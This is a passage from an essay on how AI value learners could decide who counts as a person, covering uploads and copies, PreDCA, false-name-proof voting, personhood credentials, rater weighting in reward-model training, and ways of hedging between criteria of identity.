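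Counting only the smallest minds would leave out the collective mind, while counting only the largest would leave out the citizens, who are still conscious when they make phone calls. Counting every possible subsystem would be worse, because a thing with N parts has 2ᴺ subsets. A woman with one more neuron than her neighbour would have twice as many subsystems, and twice the influence if every subsystem had equal weight.

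Tomasik has more hope for a method that describes the pattern of processing behind each kind of experience and counts only the smallest systems that fit it. That would exclude a system made of a person's body plus some air in front of her forehead. But he thinks there could be an astronomical number of patterns. For now he stays with a rough procedure of picking out the most noticeable individuals at each noticeable level and weighting them by how sentient they appear.

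Tomasik's problem is worst for people who share his view that every subsystem of the universe is conscious to some degree. Someone who thinks consciousness needs a great deal of organised processing has far fewer candidates to sort. A system that learns preferences also has an easier task than one that measures welfare, since most arbitrary subsystems make no choices. It still needs boundaries because, as he notes, a utility function comes from the preferences of a unified process.

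### A learner that looks for programs

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, has proposed a value learner that would find people by looking for programs. Her proposal is called PreDCA, short for precursor detection, classification and assistance. It works like this:

1. For each hypothesis about the universe, the system works out which programs are running.
2. It checks which of these programs are agents, and what utility function each agent has.
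3. It looks for precursors, which are agents that could have prevented the system from existing by acting differently.
4. It decides which precursors are human and follows some combination of their utility functions.

The engineer who switched on the machine and a cat that could have bitten through the power cable are both precursors, so the last step has to separate humans from other agents. Kosoy had no concrete plan for this step when she made the proposal. To serve a single user, the system would choose the precursor with the closest causal connection to itself.

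An agent that exists only because of what the system does cannot be a precursor. The system therefore gains nothing by creating people who are easy to please. It also gains nothing by changing people's values, because it follows the values they had before it acted. In theory, this removes the incentive to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

Infra-Bayesian physicalism, the theory behind PreDCA, affects how duplicates are counted. *Non-monotonic infra-Bayesian physicalism* explains that, on this view, what exists depends on which computations the universe runs, anywhere and in any way. Let Γ be the set of all conceivable combinations of answers to the calculations that matter. Each history of the physical universe is consistent with some subset α of Γ. If the answer to 7 × 9 is 63 in every member of α, the universe has carried out that calculation. If the answer differs between members, nothing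 in the universe ever depended on it.

If a second calculator works out 7 × 9, the set α stays the same, because it already excluded every answer except 63. A brain's response to an experience is also a calculation, so running an identical brain through the same experience again leaves α unchanged too. A system built on this theory would count the upload's four copies once, and X would win the meadow vote by 5 to 4.

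It would also count their pain once, the view Bostrom rejects. Such a system would have no direct reason to spare a second copy the torture the first was already suffering. It could not even represent a user's wish to spare the second copy, unless the number of copies affected some other computation. This is a serious objection to relying on the theory for welfare, although the result is convenient for voting.

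*A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* gives a reason to doubt that the method finds the programs that are actually running. It describes one program that tries to prove a formal system consistent and another that tries to prove it inconsistent. If either succeeds, the other must fail. A value-learning system that reasoned from this logical link could conclude that both programs were running when only one was. Similarly, it might count a nonexistent person because that person's behaviour followed logically from someone else's.

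### When copies stop being copies

The four copies will soon differ, for example when one hears a dog bark and the others don't. For Bostrom, this doesn't change the number of experiences, because independent copies already had one each. In the theory behind PreDCA, it changes the count immediately, because responses to different inputs are different calculations.

It is less clear whether PreDCA would then treat the copies as two users. If the relevant program is the original scan, they remain one program with different inputs, even after decades apart. If the program includes everything each copy has stored since, they become two programs as soon as one hears a dog bark that the other doesn't. Both results are unattractive, because the first merges people who may by then have opposite wishes and the second gives a person extra weight because of a trivial difference in experience.

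A designer who uses memory could wait until the copies have less in common. If each copy loses links at the same rate as the woman who kept 99.99 per cent of hers each day, the share of the original links that both copies still have after t days is 0.9999²ᵗ, which falls to one half after about nine and a half years. But Parfit used the figure of one half for the same person on successive days, and there is no special reason to apply it to two people alive at the same time.

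Somebody could exploit any threshold she chooses. The meadow vote is a tie if two of the upload's copies count as distinct, but Y wins if three do. Y's supporters could therefore show each copy a different film to make the copies count as distinct.

Statisticians have a way to avoid a sudden jump. When n measurements all have correlation ρ with one another, they contain about as much information as

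n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Four copies with a correlation of 1 would count as one person, and with a correlation of 0.5 they would count as 1.6. The trouble is that people who have never been copied can agree too. If the five villagers had a correlation of 0.9, the formula would count them as about 1.1 people, which is close to the result of the culture criterion. The designer would have to apply it only to minds with a common origin, and for that she would need a record of who came from whom.

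With such a record, she may not need to measure agreement. Parents need eighteen years to raise a new voter, so she could let a copy's vote grow at the same pace. Each of the four copies would start with a quarter of a vote and reach a full vote after eighteen years. After six years, each would have half a vote and the meadow vote would be a tie. Creating copies could still be much cheaper than raising children, so rich people might create them eighteen years ahead to gain votes.

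### One voter with many names

Online, a person can vote under twenty names without copying anything. A voting rule is false-name-proof if nobody ever benefits from casting extra votes, and it satisfies participation if nobody ever benefits from staying away. Conitzer's *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* identifies the rules that meet both conditions and treat all alternatives alike. Such a rule picks an alternative at random with some fixed probability. Otherwise it draws two alternatives at random and chooses the one that every voter prefers, or tosses a coin if the voters disagree.

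To see why, suppose that in the meadow vote the rule chooses Y with probability p when X leads 5 to 3. If four more votes for Y raised p, a supporter of Y could gain by casting them under false names. If they lowered p, a real supporter of Y would do better not to vote. So p must be the same at 5 to 3 as at 5 to 7, and by similar reasoning it must be the same whenever each side has at least one vote. A rule that treats X and Y alike must give each an even chance at 5 to 5, so it must toss a coin in every contested vote, even if X leads 999 to 1.

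All four rows of the table would produce a coin toss. Such a rule doesn't need a definition of a person, but only because it ignores almost everything people want. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025) proves that if voters may rank the alternatives in any order, no deterministic rule can be false-name-proof, satisfy participation and treat the alternatives alike all at once.

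The situation improves if casting extra votes takes money or effort. Wagman and Conitzer found the best rule for this case when there are two alternatives, and showed that it becomes almost certain to choose the majority's favourite as the number of voters grows. Anything that makes a second identity harder or more expensive to get therefore lets a system give more weight to what people want.

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to do this without giving up privacy. An issuer, such as a government, would give each person at most one credential. The holder could use it to prove to a website that a real person was behind an account without revealing who. Each website would see a different pseudonym, so websites could not link the holder's accounts even if they shared their data. The proposal relies on AI systems being unable to turn up in person at an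 office or break modern cryptography.

The best-known attempt at something similar is World, a project co-founded by Sam Altman. It photographs people's irises and gives each person one digital identity. It opened to the public in 2023, before Adler and colleagues published their proposal, and reached the United States in 2025. Regulators have been wary, and in March 2024 Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting data there. Scanning irises also doesn't prevent people from selling or lending their identities.

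A system that relied on such credentials would in effect adopt the biological version of the brain criterion, and so decide a disputed question about persons, even if its engineer only wanted to keep out fake accounts. An upload has no iris to scan and cannot visit an office in person, so the meadow vote would go to X by 5 to 3. If the upload had obtained a credential before its brain was scanned, all four copies might hold the same secret key, and a website that accepted each key once would count them as one.

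### How many votes a rater has

Developers who train chatbots on human comparisons already give people unequal weights. In comparison k, a rater chooses answer aₖ over answer bₖ, and the developers look for the reward model r that minimises

L(r) = −Σₖ ln σ(r(aₖ) − r(bₖ)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). The sum runs over comparisons, not people. If rater i supplied nᵢ comparisons, with an average loss of Lᵢ(r), the total is Σᵢ nᵢ Lᵢ(r). The number of comparisons has taken the place of the weight wᵢ. A rater who supplies 900 of 1,000 comparisons has nine times the weight of one who supplies the other 100.

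Suppose the first of these raters chooses the shorter of two answers 80 per cent of the time, and the second chooses the longer one 80 per cent of the time. The shorter answer wins 74 per cent of the pooled comparisons, so the reward model scores it about 1.05 points higher. If the raters had equal weight, the two answers would score the same.

Dividing each rater's loss by nᵢ, the number of comparisons they made, restores equal weights. This requires a record of who made each comparison, which PRISM includes. The correction also makes the result more erratic. If one rater made two comparisons and another made 900, each of the first rater's comparisons would count 450 times as much as each of the second's, so a single mistake could matter a great deal.

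Giving raters equal weights would not make training a simple sum of what they want. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) show in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when raters differ in ways the model cannot see, it ranks answers by Borda count, which gives an answer one point each time a rater ranks it above another. This happens because the best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted number of wins equal to its actual number. If raters compare every pair equally often, answers with more wins therefore get higher scores.

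Suppose 60 raters rank three answers A, B, C, and 40 rank them B, C, A. A Borda count gives A 120 points, B 60 + 80 = 140, and C 40. The model therefore scores B highest, although 60 per cent of the raters prefer A to B. Without C, A would win, so adding an answer that every rater ranks below B changes the winner. A Borda count also ignores how strongly people feel. As a remedy, *Distributional Preference Learning* has the model predict a range of scores for each answer. A wide range can reveal hidden disagreement, but not how many people are on each side.

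In 2025 Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang compared how far different training methods could fall short of the best achievable average satisfaction. In the worst case, standard methods fell much further short than a method designed to find a way of answering that raters would not, on average, reject in favour of any other. The standard methods' shortfall also depended on which pairs of answers the raters had compared.

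Thomas Kleine Buening and colleagues showed in the same year that one rater who lies about her preferences can pull a model far away from what the raters as a group want. They propose fitting a separate model to each rater and taking a cautious version of the median. A rater with 900 comparisons then contributes one estimate, just like a rater with 100. As with Conitzer's voting rules, resisting manipulation sacrifices some performance. They prove that with k raters, any method that gives nobody a reason to lie can, in the worst case, do k times worse than the best method. The median also works as intended only if every account belongs to a different person, since someone who controls six accounts out of ten can set the median wherever she likes.

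## Ways of choosing a criterion, or of doing without one

Instead of inventing a criterion, a designer could borrow the one governments use in voter registers to stop people from voting more than once. She could also use psychological links to set the weights, ask people what they take themselves to be, hedge between several criteria, or leave the question to an extrapolated version of humanity. Or she could do without a criterion by building systems that never add everybody's preferences together.

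### Copying the law

In law, a human being normally counts as one person from live birth until death, whatever happens to her memories or opinions. A designer who copied this rule would list each living human body once and give each one vote. She would have to leave out legal persons that aren't human, such as companies and the Whanganui River, which New Zealand's parliament made a legal person in 2017. To decide when a life ends, she could use the standard common in the United States, under which someone is dead once either the heart and lungs or the whole brain, including the brain stem, has stopped for good. A patient who will never wake but still breathes on her own would therefore stay on the list.

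People can use this rule without agreeing on what a person is. A Catholic who believes in souls and a follower of Parfit can use the same electoral roll. Courts have long experience with the rule, legislatures can amend it in public, and nobody can quickly acquire extra bodies to gain more votes. In the meadow vote, X wins 5 to 3 under this rule.

Registers make mistakes. Donald Miller, an Ohio man, disappeared in the 1980s, and a court declared him dead in 1994. In 2013 he appeared before a judge to have the ruling reversed. The judge refused because state law allowed only three years for such a change. A system that relied on the register would have left him out. But this is a fault in the records, since Miller plainly had a living body.

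A more serious problem is that counting bodies does not always give the number of people lawyers want. In 2000 the Court of Appeal in London considered conjoined twins, whom it called Jodie and Mary. Mary's heart and lungs could not keep her alive, so she depended on her sister's. The judges held that Mary was a person in her own right, then allowed an operation that would kill her and save Jodie. They could not have reached the first conclusion by counting separate bodies. An upload would be harder still, because legislators wrote the present rule without any experience of uploads. If Dave loses his last neuron in month 100, he comes off the list under that rule, even though he is asking to stay on it.

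A defender can reply that legislators will change the law when uploads exist, as they changed the definition of death after ventilators could keep a body breathing without a working brain. That is a reasonable way to handle new cases, though at first only people with living bodies would vote on the change. But a value learner also needs to know whether the future Dave is choosing contains what he cares about. Before the operation, he wants to know whether *he* will be alive in fifty years, and a statute that settles who will own his house doesn't answer that.

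### Letting weights follow the psychological links

Parfit's answer to Dave would be that he is asking about the wrong thing. If identity matters less than connectedness, a system doesn't need to decide whether the later patient is Dave. It can measure how strongly the two are linked and give each piece of evidence a weight to match:

û = Σₜ c(t) u(t) / Σₜ c(t)

Here u(t) is what somebody appears to have wanted at time t, c(t) is the connectedness between that time and now, and û is the system's estimate of what the person wants today. For the woman who keeps 99.99 per cent of her links each day, something she told her assistant ten years ago has a weight of 0.69, and something she told it forty years ago has a weight of 0.23, a third as much. Parfit similarly suggested in *Reasons and Persons* that a convict may deserve less punishment if he now has only weak links to himself at the time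 of the crime.

Thresholds caused most of the trouble in the hard cases, and this approach has none. Dave's record never has to close in a particular month. Nobody can gain a whole vote by showing two copies different films, because a slight difference between the copies produces only a slight difference in weight.

However, degrees of connectedness make people unequal if a designer also uses them to weigh one person against another. Suppose a council is planning a reservoir that will open in ten years, and weights each resident's wishes by how connected she is to the person who will live beside it. The stable woman gets 0.69. A man with early dementia might get 0.2, so her wishes would count more than three times as much as his. Teenagers' wishes would also count for less, since most of them will change a great deal by then. The designer could restore equality by making the weights within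 each life add up to 1, but would then need the list of persons that degrees were supposed to replace.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, raise another objection to adding up the time-slices of a life. They doubt that anyone knows how to weight past, present and future slices, and they argue that the method ignores the practical unity that makes someone a person. They cite the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's 1989 reply to Parfit, in which she argued that someone with one body can do only one thing at a time, and so has to settle her conflicts and act as a single agent whatever the metaphysics. Korsgaard also argued that most of what a person does makes sense only as part of something longer. A student at an anatomy lecture, for example, is already acting as the doctor she means to become.

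A follower of Parfit can accept much of this by using degrees of connectedness to weigh evidence but not votes. Everyone with a functioning mind today would get one vote, and connectedness would determine only how far the system relies on old records to work out what that vote should be. In the reservoir case, the man with dementia would then count fully. Korsgaard's student is no problem either, because her plan to become a doctor is something she wants now. But the system must still count the minds that exist today, and degrees of connectedness over time don't help it decide how many minds four copies or two hemispheres make.

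### Asking people what they are

Some people would regard an upload as themselves, others as a stranger with their memories. A system could ask each person and act on the answer. A research agenda by Stuart Armstrong, who showed that behaviour alone cannot reveal values, suggests how this might work. He discussed the agenda on the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019).

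Armstrong starts with "partial preferences", the comparisons a person makes in their own mental models between two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich and being poor. A system would find them by asking short hypothetical questions, because a long series of questions can create the preferences it was meant to discover. The system would group similar answers, extend them to new situations, weight them by strength, and combine them into one utility function for that person at that time. Preferences about preferences, such as wanting to be more generous, would raise or lower the weights of other preferences.

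Armstrong puts preferences about one's own identity in a separate category because they seem more fragile than preferences about the world. He considers combining them with a "smoothmin", a smoothed version of taking the lowest score, instead of adding them. Suppose Dave cares about keeping his memories and about keeping a living body. Uploading scores 9 on the first and 1 on the second, while growing old with some memory loss scores 4 on each. Uploading wins by 10 to 8 if the scores are added. One common smoothmin, −ln(e^−a + e^−b), gives uploading about 1.0 and growing old about 3.3. Dave's scores are the same in both cases, so the advice he gets depends on a formula he probably doesn't know. Armstrong would ultimately let the trade-offs in Dave's own mind determine how to combine the preferences.

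Asking the person seems right when the decision mainly affects them. If Dave would regard being uploaded as dying, even a very good philosophical argument that he would survive is a poor reason to upload him. It would be just as wrong to refuse the operation to someone who is content to live on as an upload.

A system has to single somebody out before it can ask them anything. *Combining individual preference utility functions* describes Armstrong's starting point as "a single given human", and leaves the combination of different people's preferences for later. This is usually harmless, but it causes trouble with an upload running as four copies. A system that has already counted the copies as four people will record four answers to the question "How many of you are there?", while a system that has counted them as one person will record the same answer once. The same problem would arise with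 P.S., a split-brain patient whose hemispheres named different careers, because somebody has to decide whether to question each hemisphere separately.

People could also lie about how they see themselves. In the Future of Life Institute conversation on identity, Gómez Emilsson discusses open individualism, the view that everyone is really one subject of experience. He thinks it could help people trust one another, but worries that a small group might pretend to hold it and then take power. If self-descriptions affected votes, people would also have an incentive to claim to be several persons. Honest answers vary too. Gómez Emilsson mentions that people who take MDMA may feel deeply connected to all of humanity, a feeling that could fade within days.

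One reply is to leave self-descriptions out of the count. A system could use another rule, such as the law's, to list the people, and use their answers only to interpret what they want for themselves. The circularity would then do no harm, and nobody could gain a vote by lying about their identity. But self-definition would no longer determine how many people there are.

Even in this smaller role, the answers are least reliable where a system needs them most. Ordinary words get their meaning from things that usually occur together. For "me", these are a body, a name, a set of memories and a place in a family. Armstrong proposes giving less weight to answers about extreme situations because these things may no longer occur together there, and uploading is clearly one such situation. He also suggests that a system could count unclear cases as slightly bad in themselves, so that it doesn't create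 them without a good reason. A system that followed this advice would tend not to make partial copies of people, which is probably wise whatever the truth about identity.

Armstrong admits that people's preferences about identity may not capture everything they mean by it. In that case, he thinks, somebody must work out human identity in another way, or humanity could vanish while machines still satisfied its preferences. He cites Bostrom's scenario, in which people hand over one mental task after another to automated programs until nobody is left.

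### Spreading confidence over several criteria

A designer who finds none of the criteria convincing could give each some credence, meaning a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. Expert opinion gives her good reason to hedge. Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, put 100 philosophical questions to 1,785 English-speaking philosophers around the world, although not everyone answered every question. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* include these figures:

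| Question | Answer | Accept or lean towards it |
|---|---|---|
| What is personal identity? (1,615 answers) | Psychological view | 43.7% |
| | Biological view | 19.1% |
| | Further-fact view | 14.9% |
| | Other | 31.6% |
| What happens to someone whom a teletransporter rebuilds from new matter? (1,575 answers) | Survival | 35.2% |
| | Death | 40.1% |
| | Other | 25.5% |
| What happens to someone whose brain a digital emulation replaces? (1,016 answers) | Survival | 27.5% |
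| | Death | 54.2% |
| | Other | 18.8% |

Each set of figures totals more than 100 per cent because respondents could endorse several answers. Counting only those who chose a single view, 39.4 per cent favoured the psychological view, 15.6 per cent the biological view and 13.4 per cent the further-fact view. PhilPapers warns against comparing these results directly with those from the 2009 survey, which asked a different population.

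A designer should not simply copy the percentages into her program. Nearly a third of the respondents chose "other", and the survey did not offer the culture criterion as an option. The psychological view was the most popular, yet twice as many respondents thought uploading was death as thought it was survival. These answers can be consistent, since someone can believe that identity depends on psychology and that psychology needs a living brain. But this means that even a firm credence in "the psychological view" is not enough to determine what a system should say to Dave.

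Once she has credences, the designer can use a weighted average:

V(x) = Σₖ pₖ Wₖ(x)

Here pₖ is her credence in criterion k and Wₖ(x) is the total value of outcome x if that criterion is correct. Suppose she gives 60 per cent to memory chains, 30 per cent to living brains, and 5 per cent each to running hardware and traditions. X's expected lead in the meadow vote is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 − 0.05 × 2 − 0.05 × 2 = 1 vote. If the upload starts a thousand copies instead of four, X trails by 998 votes under the hardware criterion. Five per cent of that is 49.9, so Y's expected lead becomes 48.8. The hardware criterion now determines the result, even though she considers it 95 per cent likely to be wrong, only because it counts the most individuals.

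She could prevent this by dividing each lead by the number of entries on the list. X's expected lead is then about 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the thousand copies no longer overwhelm everybody else. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend a more careful kind of scaling that gives theories the same variance when they can't be compared on a common scale. But all such methods discard information about how much is at stake. If the thousand copies really are a thousand people, all in pain, their number ought to matter a great deal.

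A parliament might handle this better than an average. Turchin and Denkenberger mention Bostrom's idea of a parliament of moral theories, and a designer could similarly assign delegates to criteria, with 60 for memory chains, 30 for living brains, five for hardware, and so on. Under simple majority rule, the 60 would win every vote. If the delegates could instead bargain across many decisions, the five for hardware might give up the copies' extra votes in exchange for a promise to relieve each copy's pain. That deal would produce the same sensible arrangement as separating votes from suffering. But the result depends heavily on the bargaining rules, since delegates who can threaten to ruin the outcome for everyone may get more than their credence justifies.

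The further-fact view causes a special problem for any kind of hedging. According to *Personal Identity*, a text on PhilArchive, nearly all theorists of personal identity today deny that it depends on separate entities such as souls. Someone can agree and still think that identity involves a further fact beyond all the facts about brains, bodies and mental events.

Dave's operation could have two outcomes. In both, the patient wakes with the same memories, behaves the same way and is equally sure that he is Dave. He is right if the further fact still holds, and he is somebody new if it does not. Any scan result or conversation is equally probable in either case, so by Bayes' rule it leaves the relative probability of the two outcomes unchanged. A system that began with even odds would still have even odds however long it kept perfect records.

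A defender of the further-fact view can reply that something may be real even if nobody can measure it, and that a cautious system should avoid the risk of destroying it. If a designer gave the view a credence of 0.15 and thought uploading had an even chance of breaking the further fact, she would add 7.5 percentage points to her estimate of Dave's risk of death. But she has no basis for the even chance, because she has no more reason to think the fact breaks during uploading than during a deep sleep, unless she relies on the brain criterion. The view therefore raises a concern but gives a value-learning system no reason to prefer one action to another.

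### Leaving it to extrapolated volition

A system could start from a provisional list of people, extrapolate what they would decide about identity if they knew more and had longer to think, and replace its criterion with theirs. The designer might hope that they would find the right one. She also wouldn't have to commit to an answer she may later regret, since she is probably less wise about identity than a whole population would be after a thousand years of study.

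To choose a criterion, CEV needs an initial list of people, and people's beliefs about identity may affect who appears on it. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 people think uploading is survival and 700 think it is death. Of the 300, 250 upload themselves, and each runs as four copies.

| Starting list | Uploading is survival | Uploading is death |
|---|---|---|
| Living bodies | 50 | 700 |
| Memory chains, with identical copies counted once | 300 | 700 |
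| Running minds | 1,050 | 700 |

People who think uploading is death stay in their bodies, and people who think it is survival upload and make copies of themselves. A list of living bodies therefore has a 93 per cent majority against counting uploads as the same people, while a list of running minds has a 60 per cent majority in favour. If extrapolation did not change these opinions, the majority on each list would support the assumption used to draw it up.

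Extrapolation is supposed to change opinions, and if better arguments would bring everyone to the same view, the starting list would make no difference. The survey results are not encouraging, since philosophers have been arguing about teletransporters for decades and remain close to evenly divided. A far longer and better-informed discussion might still produce agreement, but the results give a designer no reason to count on it.

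She could at least have the system run the extrapolation from each of the three lists and change its criterion only if all three groups reached the same conclusion. Otherwise it would keep a fallback, such as the law's rule. She would still choose the lists and the fallback, but no single list could change the criterion by itself. The check would take a lot of resources, and the groups might never agree.

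### Giving up the single total

Much of the trouble comes from trying to combine everyone's preferences. *Personal Universes* (Yampolskiy, 2019) proposes instead giving each person a simulated world that adjusts to their values. People could enter as emulations, or keep their biological bodies while robots looked after them. The other inhabitants of each world would be characters who aren't conscious. Yampolskiy thinks most people would be better off this way because nobody would have to compromise, even over small details.

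The proposal needs a list of persons more urgently than a sum does, since the system must know how many worlds to build. Yampolskiy suggests that emulations could come from different points in one person's life, each with its own simulation. Suppose ten people share 1,000 units of computing power equally, and one of them adds 90 snapshots of himself. If every simulation then gets an equal share, each gets 10 units, so he controls 910 units and the other nine people fall from 100 each to 10. Yampolskiy leaves open how a superintelligence would allocate resources between worlds. It would have to compare people's claims to do so, so the problem of aggregation returns when the computing power is divided. The system also needs a rule to ensure that the characters in each world are not persons themselves.

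Many people would also find a private world a poor substitute for this one. A mother who wants her son to recover would not be satisfied by a convincing character with his face. Yampolskiy allows people to share a universe if they agree on values they can both accept, and to "divorce" later. He recognises that a shared world fits each person's values less closely. For anyone who mainly cares about other people, the proposal would end up as negotiations between people who live together, much as in ordinary life.

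Zhi-Xuan and colleagues start from those negotiations. They argue that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, and that all relevant stakeholders should agree on these standards. A general-purpose assistant would aim to be a good assistant, which includes admitting uncertainty about what its user wants, leaving hard choices to her and refusing to harm others for her. It would still need to learn her preferences, but satisfying them would not be its whole purpose. There would be many such systems with different standards instead of one machine maximising a total for humanity.

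Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers already do something close to this. When raters judge whether a chatbot's answer is helpful or harmless, they usually apply a standard rather than express what they personally want. Simply averaging their judgements can therefore mislead. If most raters don't notice that an image demeans a minority, it will pass a majority vote. Developers might instead give more weight to the people such images are likely to harm, or give copyright holders a veto over copying their stories, even if most users would enjoy the copies.

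Roles also narrow the question of individuation. A machine that dispenses medicine has to identify the body that will receive it, and an executor's assistant has to identify who signed the will. A system that helps a family look after Margo has to consider both the woman being cared for and the woman who wrote the directive, and its standards can specify what it owes to each. None of these systems needs a definition of a person that works for every purpose, and the criterion that suits one may be wrong for another.

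Somebody must decide who the "relevant stakeholders" are, and whether four copies of an upload send one representative or four. At least one version of the agreement-based approach has an advantage over a sum here. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues refer to T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, in which the test of a principle is whether anyone could reasonably reject it. On the usual reading, people's objections are compared one at a time and never added. Suppose one rule would leave each of the four copies 5 points worse off, and the alternative would leave Ann 8 points worse off. If losses are added, Ann's outweighs the copies' by 8 to 5 when the copies count once, but theirs outweigh hers by 20 to 8 when they count separately. If single objections are compared, Ann's is stronger either way, so nobody gains by copying himself.

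This protection covers only duplication. If a system wrongly merges two people who disagree, it may lose an objection that nobody else would raise, and if it splits a life into stages, a young self may be able to block what her older self needs. Comparing single objections also has an uncomfortable result when the people are all distinct, because it would spare Ann a loss of 8 points even if a million strangers had to lose 5 each. A defender can limit the method to standards of conduct and let systems such as ambulance dispatchers count lives. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues already want different standards for different systems. But real negotiations rarely end in unanimity, and people who fail to agree usually vote, which requires a list of voters.

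Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) continue this work in *Full-Stack Alignment* with what they call thick models of value. A ranking of options doesn't show whether a preference reflects a lasting value, a craving or a response to social pressure. Plain text can be too vague. The instruction "be helpful", for example, doesn't settle whether a chatbot should answer a student's take-home exam. Thick models build in some view of what values and norms are, without deciding which ones people should hold. Such a model might admit only values that are part of living well, or only norms rooted in a community's actual practices. It might also test whether a value stays useful across many situations, or whether a new value corrects a mistake in an old one.

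The last of these could help with people who change. A woman who leaves her church after years of doubt can explain what her new view corrects in the old one. The man with frontotemporal dementia who starts spending the family's savings probably cannot. A system could treat the first change as growth and the second as damage without declaring either person a new one. It would still need a view about what counts as a correction, and people on opposite sides of a religious dispute will disagree about that.

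One working example is Moral Graph Elicitation, which Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues tried with 500 Americans in 2024. A chatbot interviewed participants about difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. It recorded their values as what they would pay attention to when making the choice, rather than as slogans. Participants then judged whether one value was wiser than another for that situation, and the researchers combined these judgements into a graph. The graph could connect values from people on different sides, which would be impossible if the method had recorded only "pro-life" and "pro-choice".

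Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. They hope such models will represent how people decide as members of a group, for instance when they ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Such models would account for culture without treating the group as a person. But the graph still depends on how many participants endorse each link, and the researchers could count participants because they had interviewed each one once.
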